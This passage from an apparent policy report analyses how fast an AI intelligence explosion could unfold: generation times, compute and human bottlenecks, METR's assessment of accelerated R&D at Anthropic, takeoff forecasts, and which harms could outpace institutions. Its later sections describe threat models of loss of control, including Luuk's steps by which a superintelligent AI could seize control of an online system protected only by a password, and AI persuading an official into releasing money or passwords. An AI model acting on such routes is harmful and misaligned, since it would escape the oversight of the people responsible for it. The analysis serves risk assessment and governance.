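
The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every automated researcher benefited from each new idea immediately. In practice, somebody has to build the better system first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how much this matters.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts with the usual equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*. (He calls the exponent *r*, but it equals 1 + λ − β, so this report calls it *p*. In the worked example, *r* and *p* are both about 1.39 because β happens to be close to 1.) In this family of equations, growth is exponential at *p* = 1. At any higher value, it is faster than exponential and always has a vertical asymptote, which means that *A* passes every finite number before a certain date.

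In other equations, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate keeps rising but is still finite on any given date. The solution is *A*₀^(e^*t*), where *A*₀ is the starting level, so the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. For example, *A* might rise from 10 to 100 in one period, to 10,000 in the next, then to 100 million and then to 10 million billion. Ord thinks AI research could follow this pattern if each researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

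This pattern is rare in the continuous equations but normal when improvement comes in steps. Suppose a new AI system arrives every three months. Only a finite number of systems can arrive before any given date, and each is better than the last by a finite amount, so growth can have no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are.

An asymptote requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough for the total to stay finite. Generations of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into one year, but if they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. Once the condition holds, the size of each improvement hardly matters, provided the improvements don't add up to a finite total.

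He illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI did the research that keeps doubling the speed of computer chips, and then ran on the faster chips. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the next six months, and chip speed would approach infinity as the four-year mark neared. Each doubling takes half as long as the last because the AI researchers themselves run twice as fast, although the chips would still take time to manufacture.

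Software progress is also delayed by training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can currently take three months or more. In the worked example, the doubling time drops below three months after only two doublings. From then on, each newly trained model has to be more than twice as good as its predecessor to stay on the curve. When the doubling time reaches a week, a model that took three months to train would need to be about 8,000 times as good as the last one. At one doubling a day, it would need to be more than 10^27 times as good.

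Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training became four times as efficient, they could produce a model of the same capability in about three weeks instead of three months. They could also use part of the gain to make the model more capable, but the run would then be shortened by less.

They could also keep improving one model with further training instead of starting from scratch. Changes to a model's scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. Further training can change the model itself, so it is the more serious route to short generations, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far it can go.

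Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would pass through several phases. It would run at human speed, accelerate as automation shortened the loop, settle into a steady exponential at machine speed once the loop could get no shorter, and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration stopped there, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

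### Would research run out of computing power?

AI research requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power. If the stock of computers is fixed, how much research can speed up depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce computers by designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, additional researchers wait for computers, and total research effort cannot rise above a fixed limit.

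*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A larger shift towards computing implies a higher σ, meaning that one input can more easily replace the other. This method gives σ = 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if *r* is above 1.

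Learning about a huge model may require huge experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured research computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, their estimate of how easily researchers can substitute for computing fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, and if they did, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI's help.

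Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. For lack of data, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this practically fixes the number of large experiments, which the second estimate depends on. The first estimate also looks fragile. It dropped to 0.89 when they calculated computing costs differently. They call the results of this check qualitatively unchanged, but the drop crosses the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible.

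The practical issue behind the two estimates is whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Developers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not affect whether an explosion happens. An explosion would be more likely if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments could replace each large one.

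A shortage of computing power might also take a while to matter. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the sceptics' formula with σ of about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, but this would still shorten a doubling time of 4.5 months to four or five days.

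The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace at σ = 0.83, four times at 0.67 and only twice at 0.5. Research could not stay at the ceiling for long, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort no longer grew. With β close to 1, each further doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. Such a bottleneck would therefore allow a burst of very fast progress, followed by a slowdown.

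### The tasks that people still have to do

The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, however fast the AI is. A laboratory that had automated almost everything could still have to wait for a person to approve an experiment or judge a result.

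Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper on this problem by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek. It finds that fast enough automation could in principle trigger an explosion anyway, because the share of tasks done by humans shrinks too quickly to hold progress back. The result assumes that AI automates both software and hardware research, so it doesn't establish that automating software research alone would be enough. The paper also defines an explosion as growth to infinity in finite time, so Ord's point about generation times is relevant here too.

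Tadepalli studies the same problem for software alone. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does per computer on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same automated workforce over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than this and none that are longer. Given how research work is distributed across short and long tasks, each doubling of the length then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Assuming a strict cutoff by length simplifies the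 problem, since a short task may be hard to automate for reasons unrelated to its length.

The calculation gives a return for each kind of improvement, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The central figure for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so it can't be used to answer the objection about large experiments.

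A return of 1.07 would technically produce an explosion, but a slow one. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last. Progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast, and by then the software would be about 200 trillion times better than at the start. Progress would almost certainly hit some limit before then. For institutions, the difference between 1.07 and 1.39 therefore matters more than the difference between 1.07 and 0.99, but the available data aren't yet enough to tell the three values apart.

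### Harder ideas and scarcer data

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical of an intelligence explosion. According to Smith's summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

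Their conclusion is compatible with the worked example, because any β above zero means that ideas are getting harder to find. At the β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, a fixed number of researchers would need about twice as long for each doubling as for the last. An explosion can still happen if the automated workforce grows fast enough to offset this. To rule one out, Garicano and Imas would have to show that β exceeds λ, meaning that ideas get harder to find faster than automated research labour can compensate.

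The technologist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the whole self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he granted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not reached the necessary threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the point at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power.

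Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer provide new data fast enough to keep AI improving even at its present pace. In mathematics and coding, developers address this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. The same method suits much of AI research, because a program can test a change and measure the result. It is often less suited to biology, where feedback from living things is slower, noisier and more expensive.

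Data may therefore limit the range of fields an explosion reaches more than its speed. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not produce good performance in fields with no clear way to score an answer. He says the usual models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the number of automated researchers grows but their intelligence does not necessarily increase. Software could become a thousand times more efficient and still be too narrow to count as superintelligence.

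### What months, weeks or hours would require

Nobody knows how much software would have to improve to take AI from human level to superintelligence. A thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, is an arbitrary yardstick for comparing takeoff lengths. The last column assumes that no research task can substitute for another.

| Time for a thousandfold gain | Average doubling time | Speed compared with a 4.5-month doubling | Largest share of research that could still need people |
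|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 days | 7.5 times | 13% |
| 3 weeks | 2 days | 65 times | 1.5% |
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 3,300 times | 0.03% |

A six-month takeoff doesn't require an asymptote, or even an *r* above 1 if automation itself brings a large enough speed-up and progress doesn't fade too soon. With three-month training runs, there would be time for two new generations, each about 32 times as good as the last. The jumps between generations could be smaller if developers could get part of the gain by training existing models further. Computing power would also have to support a sevenfold increase in research speed, which it could do at Davidson's value of σ but not at σ = 0.5. These conditions are demanding, but the evidence doesn't contradict them.

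A three-week takeoff is much harder. It requires twice the speed of Davidson's ceiling, so extra thinking would have to replace experiments more easily than in his formula. A full three-month training run wouldn't fit, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from further training or from runs that earlier progress had already cut to days. People could take part in hardly any of the work, and a laboratory that required human approval for each important step probably couldn't have a takeoff this short.

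A ten-hour takeoff would require the system to go repeatedly from an idea to a tested, working successor within about an hour. Changes to scaffolds are fast enough, but Ord expects those improvements to run out soonest. None of the estimates of *r* supports a takeoff this fast. In the worked example, doublings become hourly only after thirty earlier doublings, and by then the software has already gained a millionfold more than the yardstick requires.

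The whole gain could also arrive in a single generation, perhaps through the discovery of a missing insight of the kind Bostrom described. The equations assume that progress accumulates steadily, so they can't show how likely such a jump is. It could happen even with long training runs. A regulator might know about a run for three months and learn only at the end that the new system was far more capable than anyone expected.

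For a takeoff that builds up over many generations, the generation time is worth tracking, and Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading laboratories to report it. Growth rates alone can mislead. An AI measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would never become infinite in a finite time, although its early growth would look as if it were heading there. By contrast, if a laboratory's full training cycle fell from three months to three weeks, a regulator that needed two months to act would know it could no longer finish responding to one system before the next arrived.

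## Measurements and forecasts of the pace of AI progress

Outsiders can't time a company's training cycle, and until recently they relied mostly on the companies' own statements. The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. Most of them concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

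The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. All of METR's information about them comes from Anthropic's records and staff.

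### Two years of progress in one

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. It is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly all the tasks and later models solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

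Brinsa explains that the interval covers possible error in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which determines whether a ten-point rise near the top of the scale is as large an advance as one near the bottom. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

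METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can train models most easily on these tasks, so progress on them may be faster than on open-ended work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could find no clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and more multi-step tasks. If so, it exaggerates progress in general but is a better guide to the skills that feed back into AI research.

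METR based its overall estimate on judgment as well as the index. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a technique invented by people. METR's baseline already includes the period in which reasoning models appeared, so the doubling is in addition to whatever they contributed.

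### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but they don't account for how long it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

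On the simplest reading, doubling the pace of progress means adding an amount equal to the old pace. If AI supplied 80% of that addition, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. But this estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI contributes to AI research mainly by helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

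The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

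The two figures could still both be right. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of producing a better model 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The whole process then takes about half as long. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still require a training run that lasts weeks.

METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The review found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The same month, METR (2026) published its own survey, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped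 them.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa was writing for himself, and others at METR disagreed. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which would be false if AI writes longer or worse code.

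### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and indicate where they depended on the removed material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, though outsiders can't check its reasoning. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the question changed several times during the study.

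Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The conflict is real, since competitors could use the same details that a regulator would most want.

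Unreleased models create a second gap. In the six months before the report, Anthropic had built three models that were better than any the public could use, finishing their training in July, August–September and September–October. METR's figure of 1.9 includes these models, while Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, but including the internal models also changes the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi points out that with public models alone, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The internal models make a lasting change look more likely. A government that tracked only product launches would have had good reason to wait for more data, even though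 the company already had that data.

METR's study needed eleven weeks of access, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model in that time. New systems were therefore arriving about as fast as an outside team could assess the company. The dates don't show whether Anthropic trained each model from scratch or trained an existing one further, so they don't establish how long a full model generation takes.

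Anthropic's statements about its own pace also changed quickly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic would meet this threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation were a plausible cause.

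| Date in 2026 | Statement about the pace at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5: at least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Share prospectus: Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR: about twice as fast, with high uncertainty |
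| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one concerns a single model, while the other rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

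The August entry is more troubling. METR read a private version of that report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, almost four months passed before the company announced it, which at the doubled pace is equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

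McCandlish also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see the run begin. It accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a regulator would have to rely on Anthropic's word for the length of the delay.

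### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

Naam judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. Like Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, he concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's later report doesn't refute either analysis. It measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam's evidence concerns how well OpenAI's models do research tasks.

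A feedback loop can double the pace of progress without being able to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor illustrates this. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile with *k* = 0.5, each neutron produces half a neutron on average in the next generation. Each neutron from the source therefore leads to a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 neutrons. The pile doubles what the source supplies, but the reaction dies out if the source is removed.

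In AI research, new staff and new computers are the outside source. Anthropic kept adding both during the period METR studied, so the data can't show how much of the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding them. For the same reason, a doubled pace does not establish that the returns to research effort are above 1. The 0.5 in the example is illustrative, and nobody has measured the equivalent number for a laboratory.

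METR's finding weakens one sceptical argument, that diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more compute would prevent any noticeable acceleration. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi reports, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of his range is still within what METR considers possible.

### What a doubled pace means for response times

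If the pace of AI progress doubles, progress that used to take a year takes six months. As the table shows, this is still much slower than a takeoff that lasts days.

| Pace, relative to the old one | Time for a year of old-pace progress | Old-pace progress during a three-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 4 months | 9 months |
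| 12 times | 1 month | 3 years |
| 52 times | 1 week | 13 years |
| 365 times | 1 day | 91 years |

METR's range covers the first three rows. At those rates, an emergency order that takes three days is barely out of date when issued, because AI has advanced by less than ten days' worth of progress at the old pace. At the doubled pace, a law that took as long as the EU AI Act would apply only after ten and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. A doubled pace is therefore a serious problem for legislatures, but not for agencies that can act within days once they have noticed and understood what is happening.

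The table also assumes that the pace holds steady. METR's main comparison is between one rate before October 2025 and a faster one after it, which describes a single increase rather than continuing acceleration. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, but one doubling in one year isn't enough to tell whether or when another would follow.

### Forecasts of takeoff speed

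Most published forecasts about AI concern when a capability will arrive, and fewer address how quickly progress would continue from there. AI Impacts asked several hundred machine-learning researchers about this in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in the months before ChatGPT's release. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of that point.

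A takeoff that lasts thirty years is slow, or close to it. Yet about half of those asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, thought it had roughly an even chance or better of being right. These results are hard to reconcile, which suggests that many respondents had not worked out a consistent view. Researchers know their own field, but nobody has experienced a takeoff, and the survey predates AI doing much AI research, so the answers are best read as a record of what the profession expected in 2022.

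The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used a more explicit method for its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI at each stage. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and about 50 by that autumn, when a year's worth of progress takes about a week. Superintelligence arrives less than a year after an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

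The early figures in *AI 2027* can now be compared with METR's measurement, but they must first be converted, because they cover only algorithmic progress and METR's covers overall progress. If half of progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and computing power has kept growing at its usual rate, then algorithmic progress must be about three times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic would then have reached in October the speed that *AI 2027* forecast for January, and thezvi likewise puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same conversion gives 1.6, which would put Anthropic behind the scenario. Either way, the comparison tests only the beginning of the forecast, since the fiftyfold speed-up depends on automated researchers that do not exist yet.

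Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, goes further, writing that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. If the pace doubles each time Anthropic completes another two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the first round takes one year at the present doubled pace, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all later rounds together take another three, for a total of two years. A regulator would see little change during the first year, because the pace would stay at twice the old one. A year's worth of old-pace progress would take less than a week only in the last month or so. If each doubling required one year's worth of progress instead of two, the whole timetable would be half as long, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two figures.

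Respondents to METR's productivity survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. This is steady growth, with no sign of an explosion. But people tend to forecast their own productivity by extending past experience, so their answers would probably not reflect an approaching change in the rate.

METR's findings fit Christiano's 2018 expectation that cruder versions of AI would come first. AI that assists researchers has arrived before AI that can replace them, and the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled in the meantime. METR didn't measure the economy, so its study can't test his forecast about world output. Governments got little of the early warning he hoped for. At Anthropic, the clearest warning came from unreleased models, and the public learned of it because the company chose to give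 METR access.

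## Which harms could arrive before institutions respond

Even if Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, life outside the company may not change any faster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate three stages: inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use the products. They accept that methods can improve suddenly, but they expect the later stages to stay slow however fast methods improve, and AI to take decades to transform the economy.

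If they are right, institutions could still have years to respond to a takeoff that takes hours inside a laboratory. That is plausible for only some harms.

### Why the outside world may lag

Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests gave it information that would arrive too late on a real ward.

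Organisations also need time to learn how to use a new technology. To gain from electricity, factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. AI tools have improved a lot since then.

AI researchers seem to expect a long lag too. Sarma and colleagues report a survey whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is weak evidence, because the median forecast for full automation was 48 years later in a survey taken one year earlier.

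Science has delays of its own. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that greater intelligence helps a researcher choose which experiment to run, but doesn't make the experiment any shorter. Let *r* be the share of available hypotheses that would lead to progress, and β the probability that the researcher identifies the best one instead of guessing at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is then

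β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is productive and each test takes a month. An ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and needs about 5.3 months per discovery. A superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and needs 1.1 months. Ten discoveries that build on one another would take the ordinary researcher about four years and five months, and the superintelligent one about eleven months. Even a researcher who never chose wrongly would need ten months.

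In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish its research in the physical world, but only 9.4 in a digital one. This gap comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The model also leaves out discovery by reasoning alone, and a real laboratory could run many tests at once or find quicker ones. Physical research still has a minimum duration, but it varies by problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought likewise expects AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology much more than drug development or high-energy physics.

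### What an attacker can skip

Most of these delays come from people trying to use AI well. A hospital tests a diagnostic tool because errors would hurt its patients. Someone who wants to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need a licence, retrained staff or the hospital's agreement. Attackers can also put up with unreliable tools. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) points out that technical failures do less harm to attackers than to defenders, especially when the attackers don't mind collateral damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption therefore has little bearing on harms that need only one willing user.

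Digital attacks can also avoid the wait for physical experiments. Luuk acknowledges this exception to his argument, because software can test many ideas at once and at computer speed. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the normal-technology view, compares Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years of development and field trials, with AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Hacking falls between the two. An attacker can practise on a copy of widely used software as often as needed, but it can't copy a private network it has never seen, and a failed attempt on the real one may raise an alarm.

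Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, which gives people many opportunities to intervene. They extend this claim to AI that improves itself. But a company that uses a new model for its own research has already deployed it. No customer has to adopt it first, and regulators may not know it exists. Several of the 2026 incidents began with AI agents that companies were only testing.

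Luuk breaks a rapid catastrophe, lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks, into steps that must all happen. A superintelligent AI must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must then quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and that control must be misused. A plan that depends on new physical technology will probably stall at the learning step. But if a dangerous system is already online and protected only by a password, the AI may not need to invent anything.

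### Harms in order of speed

A harm can start slowly and then spread quickly, so the table gives separate times for starting and spreading. Both are rough judgments, counted from when AI is capable enough to help cause the harm.

| Harm | Time to begin | Time to spread or take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| Market disruption | Minutes to days | Minutes to days |
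| Persuasion | Hours | Hours for one official, weeks or months for public opinion |
| Engineered disease | Weeks to years | Weeks to months |
| Job losses | Months | Years |
| New weapons | Months to years | Years, or at once if a few are enough |

Cyberattacks come first because the attacker's tools and targets are already connected. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that modern tools can scan the entire older internet address system for potential targets in a few minutes. Markets can move just as quickly, since trading programs react to one another without waiting for people. The flash crash of 2010 happened when most of the economy used very little AI.

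How quickly persuasion can cause harm depends on how many people the attacker has to persuade. One conversation may be enough if a single official can release money or passwords. Luuk proposes requiring a second person's approval through a separate channel. In his simulation of digital research, slow authorisation for ten of the hundred steps cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Changing the outcome of an election takes longer, because many people have to see the messages and then vote.

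A company can dismiss its staff in a day, but it first needs software that does their work reliably and new ways of organising everything around it. New weapons need designs, tests, materials and factories. Forethought's thought experiment compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that the Manhattan Project produces a bomb in three months. This requires factories and physical tests to run ten times as fast too, which Narayanan, Kapoor and Luuk doubt. The thought experiment is more useful for understanding the position of decision-makers, whom Forethought compares to people who live through a century of change at the normal pace but are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

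### Countermeasures that come too late

Chan and colleagues name three ways an intelligence explosion could make AI more dangerous. Society could fail to adapt in time, people could lose oversight and control of AI, and checks on power could erode, a prospect that might lead rival states to attack first. In the simplest case of failing to adapt, AI speeds up a threat more than the measures against it. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

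Designing a vaccine faster might help little if making and delivering it still takes months. Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease, cases double every week, and nothing else slows the spread. If designing a vaccine takes four weeks and making and delivering it takes another 26, cases have time to double 30 times, more than enough to infect everyone on Earth. If AI cuts the design work to an afternoon, cases still have time to double 26 times, reaching about 6.7 billion. Cutting production and delivery from 26 weeks to ten, with the design time unchanged, would limit the outbreak to about 1.6 million cases.

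Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, and governments can order isolation long before a vaccine exists. The attacker faces physical delays too. Murphy and Stone observe that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while a cyberattack needs only a laptop. Designing a new pathogen also requires experiments. The asymmetry is therefore greatest after a release, or where the attacker can follow a known recipe. It doesn't require a fast takeoff, because a model that made a known pathogen easier to produce would create the problem even if AI never improved again.

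### Why cyber defence still takes weeks

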